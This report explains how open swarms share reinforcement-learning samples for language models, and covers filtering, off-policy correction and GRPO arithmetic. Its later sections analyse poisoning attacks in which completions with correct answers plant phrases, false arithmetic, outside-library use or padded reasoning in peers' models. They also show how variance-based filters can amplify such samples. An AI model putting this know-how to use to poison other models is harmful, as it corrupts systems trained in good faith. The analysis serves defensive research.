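# Trusting and Filtering Training Samples from Peers in Open Swarms

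## How an open swarm shares training samples and why contributors cannot be trusted

An open swarm is a network that anyone may join, in which independently run computers share training samples for language models over the internet. Each computer, or node, generates samples, trains a model on samples, or does both. Working examples appeared in 2025, when companies such as Gensyn and Prime Intellect moved part of language model training from data centres to strangers' machines.

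Reinforcement learning, the part that moved, is a late stage of training. It starts after a model has learnt to predict text from a large body of writing. The model then answers questions, a scoring rule grades the answers, and training makes the well-graded answers more probable. For mathematics and programming, the scoring rule can be a short program that compares the final answer with a known correct one or runs the generated code against tests. This kind of score is called a verifiable reward, and it is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.

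The text that is scored is a completion, which is one answer that a model generates to a prompt, including its written reasoning. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) describes a common rule for reasoning tasks. A completion earns the full reward if it places its reasoning and final answer between the right markers and the final answer is correct. Otherwise, it earns nothing. The content of the reasoning does not affect the reward.

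### How GRPO turns rewards into training

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method behind all the systems in this section. For each prompt the model generates a group of completions. Completion *i* receives a reward $r_i$, and from the rewards of the whole group GRPO computes an advantage for it:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

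Here $\mu_r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. Training makes a completion more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, with a larger change the further the advantage is from zero. Earlier methods needed a second neural network to estimate how well the model would do on a prompt, but GRPO uses the group mean instead.

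Suppose a model generates four completions and only one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct completion gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If three of the four were correct, each correct completion would get about 0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. A correct completion therefore gets three times as large an advantage when it is the only correct one as when it is one of three. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

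The exact values depend on whether the sum of the squared deviations is divided by four or, as statisticians do for a sample, by three. Dividing by three gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice, along with group size and the diversity of the rewards, among the things that affect how informative the estimate is. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards are equal.

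GRPO gives every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a completion the same advantage, whether the token belongs to the decisive calculation or to a stray remark.

This kind of training is easy to spread over many machines because generating completions takes most of the computing and needs little communication. Templar Research's *grail-v0*, an account of one such system, cites roughly four times as much computation for generation as for training. Computers that share completions exchange a few pages of text per prompt, which an ordinary internet connection can carry, while computers that jointly train one model in the usual way must exchange data on the scale of the model itself.

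### One round of SAPO

Gensyn, a company that builds networks for decentralised machine learning, published a method for such sharing in September 2025. Amico, Passamani Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing is Caring*, call it Swarm sAmpling Policy Optimization, or SAPO. There is no central trainer and no common model. Each node owns a model, trains it, and borrows samples from its peers. The unit of exchange is a rollout, meaning the set of completions for one prompt, and a rollout that a node takes from a peer is an external rollout. A round runs as follows:

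1. The node picks a batch of questions from its own dataset, in which every question comes with a reference answer. Its model generates several completions for each.
2. For some or all of these questions, the node broadcasts a bundle in plain text. The bundle holds the question, the reference answer, the completions, and metadata that specify how a program can check an answer.
3. The node assembles a training set from *I* of its own rollouts and *J* external ones. It alone decides how to choose among the rollouts on offer.
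4. The node scores everything in the training set with its own reward function.
5. The node updates its model. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm will do, and Amico and colleagues used GRPO.

With *J* at zero, the procedure reduces to ordinary training in isolation.

In controlled experiments, Amico and colleagues ran eight nodes, each with a copy of Qwen2.5, a small open model with half a billion parameters. The questions came from ReasoningGYM, a program that generates new puzzles in logic, arithmetic and similar fields, with a checker for each. In one configuration, every node answered four questions with eight completions each and shared all four rollouts, a rollout being a question with its completions. Each node then took four of the 28 rollouts shared by its seven peers and trained on 64 completions, half its own and half from peers. Total reward was 94 per cent higher than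 without sharing.

Sharing samples as plain text lets different models take part. Each family of models splits text into tokens in its own way, so the receiving node re-encodes the text and computes the probability its own model would have assigned to each token. It then trains as if its own model had written the text, which Amico and colleagues point out it can do however unlikely the text is. A sample is off-policy if it comes from any model other than the current version of the one being trained. GRPO normally accounts for this by comparing the current model's probability for each token with that of the model that generated it. Decoded text doesn't include the generating model's probabilities, so SAPO uses the receiving model's instead. The update therefore treats a sentence the receiving model would almost never have produced the same way as one it produces routinely. This allows both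 good and bad ideas to spread from one node to another.

The receiver also depends on the sender for the reference answer, which arrives in the bundle even though the reward function is local. A peer could send the question "What is 2 + 2?" with the reference answer 5, six completions that conclude 5 and two that conclude 4. A receiver that trusts the bundle will give the six a positive advantage and the two a negative one, and so train its model toward the wrong answer even though its reward function works correctly. A node could recompute the answer to simple arithmetic, or look up the answer to a question from a public dataset. Blagoev and colleagues assume something similar in their analysis, where every node holds the questions and the correct answers or tests. Receivers then don't need to trust the sender's reference answer, but every attacker has the correct answers too.

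### Untrusted generators and a trusted trainer

The alternative is to let strangers generate the samples while a single trusted party trains the one model.

Prime Intellect, a company that runs a marketplace for computing power, took this approach in May 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three roles. Inference workers, which can be anyone's machines, download the current model, generate completions and upload them in files. Trusted validators check each file, or a random selection, using TOPLOC, a method that tests whether the worker ran the right model. A trusted cluster trains on the accepted files with GRPO and sends out new weights, the numbers that make up the model. If a file fails, the protocol fines the worker that sent it and evicts that worker from the pool. Each training step used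 4,096 completions, 16 for each of 256 prompts. Because new weights took 14 minutes on average to reach the workers, the completions came from a version of the model at least two steps old.

In grail-v0 the roles are similar, but the timing differs. Templar Research built the system on Bittensor, a network that supplies participants with identities and payments. "Miners" generate completions, which Templar Research calls rollouts. Validators check a selection of them and assign each miner a weight that determines its pay. A central trainer updates the model, which in the first run was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training runs in windows of about six minutes. Validators check the completions from one window during the next, while the trainer is already learning from them, so a dishonest miner can influence one window of training before anyone notices. Templar Research accepts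 this because the trainer takes samples only from miners with a good record and because punishment follows in the next window. In its experiments the delay did not destabilise learning.

The two systems also differ in who computes the reward. INTELLECT-2's workers ran the tests on generated code themselves, and its validators checked that the reported rewards and advantages fell within set bounds. In grail-v0, the validators recomputed the reward for the completions they sampled.

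A central trainer makes samples easier to check, because every generator is supposed to run one known model and a validator can run the same model for comparison. But a bad sample that passes the check does more harm, because it reaches the only model being trained. In SAPO, a bad sample reaches only the nodes that happen to draw it, but nobody checks it for them.

None of these systems has an obvious way for a stranger to join today. Gensyn's swarm software, RL Swarm, replaced the puzzles from the SAPO work with a programming environment called CodeZero, according to the project's code page, *RL Swarm*. Gensyn has since paused the project. The documentation page, *RL Swarm (Paused)*, lists no official swarms, although users may still join community-owned ones, and refers visitors to Delphi, a set of tools for information markets. Gensyn launched Delphi in April 2026, and the company's home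 page, *machines that predict the future*, now describes its mission as forecasting.

INTELLECT-2 was a two-week experiment. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, a model with 106 billion parameters. Prime Intellect trained this model on 512 Nvidia H200 data-centre processors, according to Sacra's company profile *Prime Intellect*, whereas INTELLECT-2 used a mixed pool of contributed machines. The company has since turned its training software into a managed service, Lab, which became generally available in May 2026.

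It is less clear whether grail is still running. Covenant AI, the team behind it, was still reporting progress in February 2026, according to The TAO Daily. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that the team left Bittensor in April and accused one of the network's founders of controlling a supposedly decentralised system. MyToken's *Covenant AI Leaves Bittensor and the Ecosystem Takes a Hit* lists grail among the three projects the team had run there. Covenant AI said it would continue its work on decentralised training elsewhere. The evidence on open swarms thus comes mostly from short experimental runs, with very little from mature services.

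### Who answers which prompt, and with which model

Swarms differ in two further respects that affect both attacks and defences. Blagoev and colleagues, two of whom work at Gensyn, supplied the vocabulary.

Nodes can divide the prompts vertically or horizontally. In vertical sharing, each node chooses some prompts and writes all the completions for them. In horizontal sharing, all nodes work on the same prompts and each writes some of the completions. Blagoev and colleagues used four nodes, 32 prompts and 12 completions per prompt in their experiments. Each node therefore writes 96 completions under either scheme, either all 12 for eight prompts (vertical) or three for each of the 32 prompts (horizontal). A dishonest node has more influence under vertical sharing because advantages are relative to the group. It writes the entire group, so it can set the mean itself, and it does so on prompts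 it chose. Under horizontal sharing it writes only three of the 12 completions, and the nine honest ones also affect the mean.

The other difference is that nodes in a homogeneous swarm all hold the same model weights, while in a heterogeneous swarm the weights differ and the model designs may too. This matters mainly for defence. A node in a homogeneous swarm can run a stranger's completion through its own copy of the model to check whether that model could plausibly have produced it. This check is unreliable in a heterogeneous swarm, because an implausible completion may come from a different model, and no node can keep a copy of every other node's model.

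SAPO is vertical and heterogeneous. Even in its controlled experiments, the eight models start out identical but diverge as each trains on its own mixture of samples. INTELLECT-2 is homogeneous, except that workers can hold different versions of the weights while an update is being distributed. Its workers can't choose their own prompts. Each worker's questions are determined by a number computed from its address, the training step and how many submissions it has already made, and validators can repeat the calculation.

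### Why honesty cannot be assumed

These systems are designed to be open, which also makes their contributors hard to trust. Gensyn advertised RL Swarm to "anyone, anywhere", and a consumer laptop was enough to take part. Thousands of nodes joined the public demonstration of SAPO, many of them only for a while. An operator cannot vet so many participants, and removing one does little good if they can return under a new name. One party may also run many identities at once, known as Sybil identities.

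Payment gives some participants a reason to cheat. Validators in grail-v0 score a miner by the number of valid completions it submits per window. Templar Research reports that its standard software on a single A100, a data-centre processor, produces about 128 completions per window, while the most productive miner submitted more than 7,000. Much of that gap probably reflects better engineering and more hardware, which the payment was meant to encourage. But the same payment also rewards any shortcut the validators miss. Jaghouar and colleagues designed their checks against contributors who might cut long completions short to save computing time, generate with a smaller model, or answer easy or already completed questions. Templar Research found miners using a smaller model in practice.

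It is harder to say how much money was at stake in the swarms without a central trainer. Blagoev and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they knew of no active decentralised reinforcement learning system with monetary incentives. A month later Gensyn (2025) announced a token sale with a bonus for participants in its test network, which RL Swarm users could connect their nodes to. Participation may therefore have been worth money even where no one paid for individual samples. Attackers who want to plant a behaviour in other people's models have a reason to take part even without payment.

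A receiver gets only text, sometimes with numbers attached, and cannot observe the machine or model that produced it. Jaghouar and colleagues concede that nothing inherently guarantees that untrusted workers compute faithfully, which is why they built the checks. In SAPO, the completions need not come from a model at all. Amico and colleagues remark that a human could in principle write them, and they consider this an attractive possibility, given incentives for earnest contributions.

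Strict checks can also penalise honest contributors, because honest faults can look like fraud. The same model gives slightly different internal values on different graphics processors, drivers and software libraries, so a validator that demanded exact agreement would reject work from honest nodes. Templar Research therefore had to build a tolerance into its main check. Another of its checks, on how probable the tokens in a completion are, sometimes flagged honest miners because of natural variation in the text, so Templar Research penalised a miner only when a significant fraction of its sampled completions failed. Corrupted downloads can also make an honest node look dishonest. An INTELLECT-2 worker assembled 62 gigabytes of weights from pieces, and an error in any piece would have left it running the wrong model and facing a penalty. Each worker therefore computed a checksum, a short fingerprint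 of the file, and discarded the weights if the checksum did not match the trainer's.

SAPO lets each node filter samples as it likes. The paper lists filtering strategies as future work, especially for large swarms "where trust cannot be assumed".

### Three kinds of bad sample

Separating bad samples by the sender's motive is useful because a filter needs to catch different things depending on why a sample is bad.

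Some samples are poor even though the sender followed the rules. The sender's model may be weak, or the question may have been so easy or so hard that every completion earned the same reward. These samples mainly waste computation, but a node that relies heavily on weaker peers may also pick up their errors.

Other samples are fakes, which the sender produces to collect pay or credit without doing the work. The completion may come from a smaller model than the agreed one, or stop before the reasoning is finished. The sender doesn't care what the trained model learns and wants the sample to pass with as little work as possible. A check that makes faking take as much work as honest generation therefore removes the reason to fake.

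A poisoned completion is one that someone has written to earn a high reward while teaching an unwanted behaviour. Blagoev and colleagues give the example of a correct solution to a word problem with an irrelevant phrase at the start of the reasoning. The attacker wants to influence other models rather than save effort, and may do more work than an honest node, for instance by composing solutions by hand. Making completions harder to generate is therefore a weak deterrent. The reward offers no protection either, since the final answer is correct.

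A contributor's motive can't be seen in a sample's text, and contributors with different motives can have similar effects. Some miners in grail-v0 altered the first few tokens of a completion to insert a shortcut or the answer itself, presumably for pay. With the answer already at the start, the model did not have to reason its way to it, and the completions became much shorter. Such samples reach the trainer with the right answer and a full reward, but they demonstrate how to skip the reasoning.

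## Low-quality samples: what they do to training and how nodes select useful ones

Even when every contributor is honest, a node can learn less by taking too much from its peers. Amico and colleagues measured this effect in controlled experiments on SAPO. They trained eight copies of Qwen2.5 for 2,000 rounds on nine families of ReasoningGYM puzzles, including base conversion, fraction simplification, calendar arithmetic and propositional logic. Every node trained on eight rollouts per round, each with eight completions, and only the split between its own rollouts and external ones varied.

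| Own / external rollouts per node | Rollouts generated by the whole swarm per round | Total reward over all nodes and rounds | Change from no sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 0 | 64 | 561.79 | – |
| 6 / 2 | 48 | 854.43 | +52.1% |
| 4 / 4 | 32 | 1,093.31 | +94.6% |
| 2 / 6 | 16 | 945.87 | +68.4% |

Every sharing arrangement beat training in isolation, but the benefit shrank once external rollouts outnumbered a node's own. At 2/6, the nodes repeatedly reached peaks about as high as at 4/4 and then lost much of their gains. These swings grew with the external share. They remained after Amico and colleagues averaged the rewards over 100 samples at a time, so a run of hard questions is an unlikely cause.

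Amico and colleagues offer two explanations. Strong nodes that rely on external rollouts may pick up the errors of weaker ones, and the shared pool may deteriorate when nodes draw a lot from it and contribute little. At 4/4, a node's seven peers offer 28 rollouts for four places in its training set, but at 2/6 they offer only 14 for six. The average rollout at 2/6 therefore ends up in three other nodes' training sets instead of one, so a poor batch reaches much of the swarm. The experiments did not test the two explanations separately.

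### How much of the gain comes from selection

Amico and colleagues mention a weakness in the comparison with the baseline. Nodes that shared could discard every external rollout with zero advantage and then draw at random from the rest, whereas nodes in the baseline had to train on everything they generated.

A rollout with zero advantage takes up a place in the training set and contributes nothing. At the start of an update, GRPO changes the model in the direction

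$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat{A}_i\,\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$$

where $G$ is the number of completions for question $q$, $|o_i|$ is the length of completion $i$ in tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token. If all the rewards are equal, every $\hat{A}_i$ is zero and the whole sum vanishes. Only auxiliary terms remain, such as a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and SAPO's experiments set that penalty to zero.

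How often this happens depends on how hard the questions are. If each completion has a 5 per cent chance of being correct, all eight fail with probability $0.95^8$, or about 66 per cent, so only about a third of rollouts are informative. A node in the baseline would get about 2.7 informative rollouts out of eight. At 4/4, it would get 1.3 from its own four and four more from the filtered pool, or 5.3 in total. The total would be 4.0 at 6/2 and only 5.1 at 2/6, because the pool would often run short.

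These figures rank the four arrangements in the same order as the measured rewards, although they leave out any benefit from seeing a peer's ideas. The 5 per cent success rate is illustrative, and actual rates would have varied between puzzles and changed as the models improved. At a success rate of 50 per cent, fewer than one rollout in a hundred would be empty and selection would hardly matter. Still, selection could plausibly account for a large part of the 94 per cent gain. A fairer baseline would let isolated nodes generate spare rollouts and discard the empty ones.

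When training INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues did something similar, requesting completions until they had a full batch with non-zero advantages. They also removed unsuitable questions in advance. In a trial with a smaller model, rewards barely improved on the full mathematics dataset, but rose markedly once the team kept only problems that the model had solved between one and four times in eight attempts. Discarding completions still wastes the work of generating them. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a fixed allowance of eight completions per question, which is too few to produce a single success on a hard question and more than an easy one needs.

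Sharing appears to have some effect of its own. In early experiments, Amico and colleagues gave an extra reward for correct formatting, then dropped the reward because the format the checkers expected spread through the swarm almost immediately without it.

In the public demonstration, nodes with different hardware and models drew external rollouts uniformly at random, with no filter. After each round, a node could ask a judge run by Gensyn for a ReasoningGYM question, and the judge scored its single answer. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters did significantly better in the swarm than in isolation after about 175 rounds. The stronger Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, did about equally well either way.

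These results are less reliable than the controlled ones. Because nodes joined and left, Amico and colleagues normalised the round count by how long each node had participated. They suspect that unfiltered sampling filled the training sets with rollouts that carried no useful signal, and that better selection would let stronger models benefit too, but they did not test this in the demonstration.

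### What goes wrong with text from another model

An informative rollout can still harm training if it comes from a model that writes very differently from the learner. External samples are off-policy, and GRPO's basic calculation assumes that the model learns from its own text.

Peer samples are hard to learn from partly because reinforcement pushes hardest on unlikely tokens. A language model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. When training reinforces a token, the push on its score is proportional to one minus its current probability. A token at 90 per cent therefore receives a push of 0.1, and a token at 0.1 per cent receives nearly 1. Such unlikely tokens seldom appear in the model's own text but may appear in every sentence of a peer's, where they pull the learner towards the peer's wording as well as its solution. Unlikely wrong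 answers cause a different problem, because the learner uses its update to avoid mistakes it would hardly ever have made.

The standard remedy is an importance weight. If a peer writes a certain phrase ten times as often as the learner would, a weight of one tenth cancels the excess. GRPO applies such a weight to every token and limits its effect by clipping. Without auxiliary terms, token $t$ of completion $i$ contributes

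$$\min\!\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right),\qquad \rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}$$

to the quantity that training maximises. GRPO averages these contributions over the tokens of each completion and then over the group. Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability under the model that generated the text. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token in a good completion stops receiving encouragement once its probability has risen by 20 per cent. SAPO's experiments used 0.2 for the lower limit and 0.28 for the upper one.

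The clip does not limit the update when a completion has a negative advantage and the ratio for one of its tokens is large. If the ratio is 100, for example, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the update can be enormous. Jaghouar and colleagues traced sudden spikes in their training to this case. They capped the ratio for negative advantages, using a cap of 4 in the main runs, and training became much more stable.

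SAPO puts the receiving model's own probabilities in the denominator of each ratio. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) describes the same option, which relies on the clip to limit the effect of the mismatch between models. But every ratio is then exactly 1 when the update begins, so the clip limits how far the model moves in that round without discounting text from other models.

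Alternatively, peers can send their probabilities along with the text. If the models divide text into different tokens, these probabilities must be translated. Liu and colleagues add up the peer's log-probabilities for each word and spread the total evenly over the learner's tokens for that word. Even correct weights can be very uneven, which lets a few samples dominate the update. Their analysis expresses this effect as a factor of $1+\chi^2$, where $\chi^2$ measures how far the learner's distribution is from the peer's. If the learner chooses between two phrasings equally often and the peer uses one of them 99 per cent of the time, this factor, which equals the average squared weight, is about 25, compared with 1 for identical models. In an open swarm, the probabilities also come from a stranger, who can raise a sample's weight by understating them.

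### How different can the models be?

Training on completions from a slightly older version of the same model seems harmless. In trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that completions from a version up to four steps old produced the same reward curve as fresh ones. Templar Research reports a similar match for grail-v0 with completions up to eight steps old, although it compared only one run of each kind.

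Sharing between models that start out different is riskier. In *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested them on seven benchmarks. Their comparison included training alone with GSPO (a relative of GRPO that computes one importance weight per completion), sharing completions without correction, and sharing with their method, HACPO. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

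| Model (partner) | Before training | Alone | Sharing, uncorrected | Sharing, HACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (Qwen3-4B-Instruct) | 63.5 | 68.4 | 58.3 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (Qwen3-4B) | 78.9 | 79.9 | 69.1 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base (Qwen3-4B-Base) | 33.8 | 46.7 | 42.5 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base (Qwen3-1.7B-Base) | 41.2 | 57.8 | 52.6 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base (Llama3.2-3B-Instruct) | 41.2 | 57.8 | 52.6 | 59.7 |
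| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct (Qwen3-4B-Base) | 28.9 | 35.1 | 29.4 | 39.0 |

All six models performed worse with uncorrected sharing than when trained alone, and the first two performed worse than before this training. Those two have the same architecture and size and differ only in their earlier training, so models with the same design can still be incompatible. These results are hard to reconcile with SAPO's gains. One likely reason for the difference is that SAPO's eight models began as identical copies and its nodes discarded empty rollouts.

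HACPO changes several things at once. It takes the importance weight of a whole completion as a geometric mean over tokens:

$$s=\frac{\pi_{\text{learner}}(y)^{1/L}}{\pi_{\text{peer}}(y)^{1/L'}}$$

where $L$ and $L'$ are the lengths of completion $y$ in the learner's and the peer's tokens. Without the mean, the weight would vanish for long texts. A ratio of 0.9 on each of 100 tokens multiplies out to about 0.00003, but its geometric mean is still 0.9. HACPO then shrinks weights below 1 further and clips them to a range that starts at 0.8 to 1 and narrows as a round proceeds. It also adjusts for ability, by comparing the models' average rewards on the current batch: if the peer scores twice as high as the learner, the learner doubles the advantage of the peer's completions.

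The corrected method also beat a model that trained alone with twice as many completions, by 3.6 percentage points on average, so extra data does not explain the gain. The uncorrected runs had none of HACPO's adjustments, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from missing importance weights. Zhang and colleagues tested clipping on only one pair of models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, and training became severely unstable without it.

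### Adjusting how much to borrow

SAPO fixes the split between a node's own rollouts and external ones in advance, and Amico and colleagues leave adaptive rules to future work. Zhang and colleagues' ability ratio is an adaptive rule because it changes each peer's influence as the models improve.

Liu and colleagues tested a stricter rule. Their learner trains on its own completions as usual and borrows only when it has failed every attempt at a question that a peer has solved. GRPO provides no signal in these cases. The learner picks one of the peers' correct completions at random and adds a term to its training objective that directly raises the probability of that text.

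They compared borrowing only after failure with putting all the peers' completions into the learner's training set, using two small Qwen models and a set of competition mathematics problems. Full pooling lowered average accuracy. It helped the stronger model for parts of the run but held back the weaker one. Borrowing only after failure matched or beat isolated training at almost every checkpoint. A third method shared only the rewards, which the learner used to adjust the advantages of its own completions. This was stable and stayed at or above isolated training for most of the run. It kept peers' text out of the training set, but the learner never saw a solution that it could not find itself. Each curve comes from a single training run, so small differences between the methods may be noise.

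### Choosing the most informative completions

Once the empty groups are gone, a node may still have more completions than it has the compute to train on. Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) proposed a rule for choosing among them, called PODS, in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*. The model generates $n$ completions for a question and trains on the subset of $m$ whose rewards have the largest variance. They prove by an exchange argument that the best subset always consists of the $k$ highest rewards and the $m-k$ lowest, for some $k$. If a chosen completion's reward lies closer to the subset's mean than that of an unchosen one on the same side, swapping the two never reduces the variance. A program can therefore find the best subset by sorting the rewards and trying each $k$. When rewards are only 0 or 1, taking half from the top and half from the bottom is optimal.

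The arithmetic of GRPO suggests why variance is a sensible target. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a share $p$ of correct completions, the average size of the advantages is

$$p\cdot\frac{1-p}{\sigma}+(1-p)\cdot\frac{p}{\sigma}=2\sigma,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

so the average push per completion grows with the standard deviation. If eight of 64 completions are correct, the average advantage has a size of 0.66. Keeping those eight and eight wrong ones raises it to 1, with a quarter of the training work.

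Xu and colleagues tested PODS on school mathematics, competition mathematics and chemistry questions, with models of three to seven billion parameters. In every setting, it reached ordinary GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times as fast. In one of these settings, it also beat choosing completions at random and choosing only those with the highest rewards, a rule that leaves the model without examples to avoid. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping between a quarter and a half of the completions. Selection makes training somewhat off-policy, even if the model wrote everything itself, because the chosen completions no longer follow the model's own distribution.

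Templar Research ranks whole groups instead. In grail-v0, miners produced three to four times as many completions as the trainer could use in each window. The trainer discarded groups whose completions all earned the same reward, scored the rest on reward per token and on how much the advantages varied within the group, and trained on the top-scoring fraction. Templar Research says this made training more efficient and stable, but its published comparisons do not isolate the effect of the ranking.

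### Repeated training on generated text

Nodes select samples one batch at a time, but the swarm trains on its own output for thousands of rounds. Each node's text reflects what it learnt from earlier shared text, and other nodes then learn from it. If a program checks every answer against a reliable key, wrong answers do not systematically accumulate, because a wrong completion always gets a negative advantage in a group that also contains correct ones. However, the check does not help preserve variety in the reasoning.

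There is some evidence that pooling completions can reduce variety. When Liu and colleagues pooled all completions, the stronger model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell below that of a model trained alone. Borrowing only after failure did not have this effect.

Long training can also break down without any sharing between different models. In trial runs by Jaghouar and colleagues, entropy fell at first, then began to rise after roughly 150 steps, and the model collapsed soon afterwards. They also found that QwQ-32B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, was less stable than another model built on the same pre-trained base. They hypothesize that each round of reward training makes the next harder to keep stable. All these experiments used verified rewards, as did SAPO's, where models went through cycles of learning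 and forgetting. Checking answers is evidently not enough to keep repeated training stable, but without a matching run that had no verifier, the experiments cannot show how much damage the checks prevented.

### Why usefulness filters can favour poisoned samples

All these rules filter completions by reward or by a value calculated from rewards, so a poisoned completion passes as easily as an honest solution. A contributor who writes a whole group can also get past the zero-advantage filter by including one deliberately wrong answer.

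PODS can increase the influence of a poisoned completion. Suppose that four of 64 completions for a hard question are correct, and one of those four is poisoned. Random selection of 16 would discard the poisoned completion three times out of four, but maximising variance always keeps all four correct completions. It also increases the poisoned completion's weight in the update, which is its advantage divided by the number of completions used, from about 0.06 with all 64 to about 0.11 with the selected 16.

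Ranking by reward per token has a similar weakness because it favours short correct answers. In some grail-v0 completions, miners had inserted the answer into the opening tokens. These completions were unusually short, so the ranking may have moved their groups towards the top.

Adjusting for ability helps an attacker who knows the answers. If the attacker's completions are always correct and the learner succeeds half the time, Zhang and colleagues' ratio doubles the attacker's influence. Their importance weight barely penalizes a short insertion because it averages over the whole text. If the learner assigns each of five tokens a probability a thousand times lower than the peer does, the weight of an otherwise ordinary 300-token completion falls only to about 0.89.

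A node that borrows only after failing a question accepts fewer external completions, but it has no correct solution of its own to compare them with. If an attacker is the only peer that solved the question, the node trains directly on the attacker's text.

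## How a sample with a correct answer can poison the models that learn from it

A poisoned completion works because the reward checks only the format and the final answer, while training reinforces every token, including a stray phrase or a false step in the reasoning. Blagoev and colleagues built their attacks on this mismatch. They argue that scoring the reasoning step by step would not fix it, because such rewards still check only particular features of each step rather than every word.

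### Why a minority of samples is enough

Suppose that a share $p$ of the completions in a group are poisoned and correct, and that all the honest ones fail, as they often do early in training. The mean reward is then $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and each poisoned completion has the advantage

$$\hat{A}=\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

The advantage is larger when poisoned completions are rarer, but then fewer of them contribute to the update. Blagoev and colleagues therefore multiply the advantage by the share, which gives the combined push of all the poisoned completions:

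$$p\,\hat{A}=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The effect is largest, at 0.5, when half the group is poisoned. It falls to 0.4 when a fifth is poisoned and to 0.28 when one of 12 completions is. An attacker who supplies a fifth of the group instead of half needs 60 per cent fewer samples and loses only 20 per cent of the effect.

It does not help that the model would hardly ever write the planted text itself. Take a phrase at the very start of the reasoning, where all the completions for a prompt have the same text before them. Reinforcing the phrase's first token raises its score in proportion to $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is its current probability, and reinforcing any other token in that position lowers its score in proportion to $\pi$. If the completions are equally long and the honest ones have an average advantage of $\bar{A}_h$, the total push on the token's score is proportional to

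$$p\hat{A}(1-\pi)-(1-p)\bar{A}_h\,\pi \;=\; p\hat{A}-\pi\left[p\hat{A}+(1-p)\bar{A}_h\right] \;=\; p\hat{A}$$

The term in square brackets is the average advantage of the whole group, which is always zero. The score therefore rises at the same rate however improbable the phrase was at the start. Because probabilities depend exponentially on scores, this steady rise causes little visible change for a long time, and then the phrase rapidly becomes dominant.

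The push weakens as honest nodes get better at the task. If a share $q$ of the honest completions are correct, the share of correct completions in the whole group is $m=p+(1-p)q$, and the combined push of the poisoned completions is $p\sqrt{(1-m)/m}$. The table shows this for a group of 12 completions, three of them poisoned.

| Correct honest completions (of 9) | Advantage of each poisoned completion | Combined push |
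|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

Blagoev and colleagues modelled the same decline with honest rewards drawn from a normal distribution. They found that poisoned completions still had a strong effect when honest ones earned 0.4 on average, a level that models may not reach on hard tasks until well into training. Training also never pushes the model away from a poisoned completion with full reward, because its reward cannot fall below the group's mean. Poisoned samples therefore have the most influence early in training, and later ones don't undo it.

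An attacker who writes whole groups, as in vertical sharing, can avoid the decline by choosing how many completions in each group fail. If the attacker wrote a quarter of all groups and poisoned half of each, their push averaged over the batch would be 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125, throughout training. If they instead wrote a quarter of the completions in every group, as in horizontal sharing, their push would start at 0.43 and drop below 0.125 once about 73 per cent of honest completions were correct. By this calculation, horizontal sharing gives the attacker more influence at first and less later.

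### Four attacks on a small swarm

Blagoev and colleagues tested the idea on four nodes, one of them malicious. The nodes trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters. For three attacks, they used the general base model and GSM8K, a dataset of school-level word problems. For the fourth, they used a version specialised in programming, which had to answer mathematics questions by writing a Python program.

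The attacker supplied 96 of the 384 completions in each iteration, or a quarter. The effect depended on this share rather than on the number of nodes, because every node trained on all the completions. Two attackers among eight nodes would have supplied the same share. Each attack ran for 100 iterations with five random seeds, and Blagoev and colleagues compared the averages with runs in which all the nodes were honest.

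| What the attacker wanted honest models to do | Sharing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a fixed phrase into the reasoning | Horizontal | In almost 100% of honest completions by about 40 iterations |
| Calculate that 2 and 2 make 5 | Vertical | Success rate levelled off at about 90% |
| Use an outside code library | Horizontal | Success rate of over 50% |
| Write needlessly long reasoning | Vertical | Completions more than twice as long |

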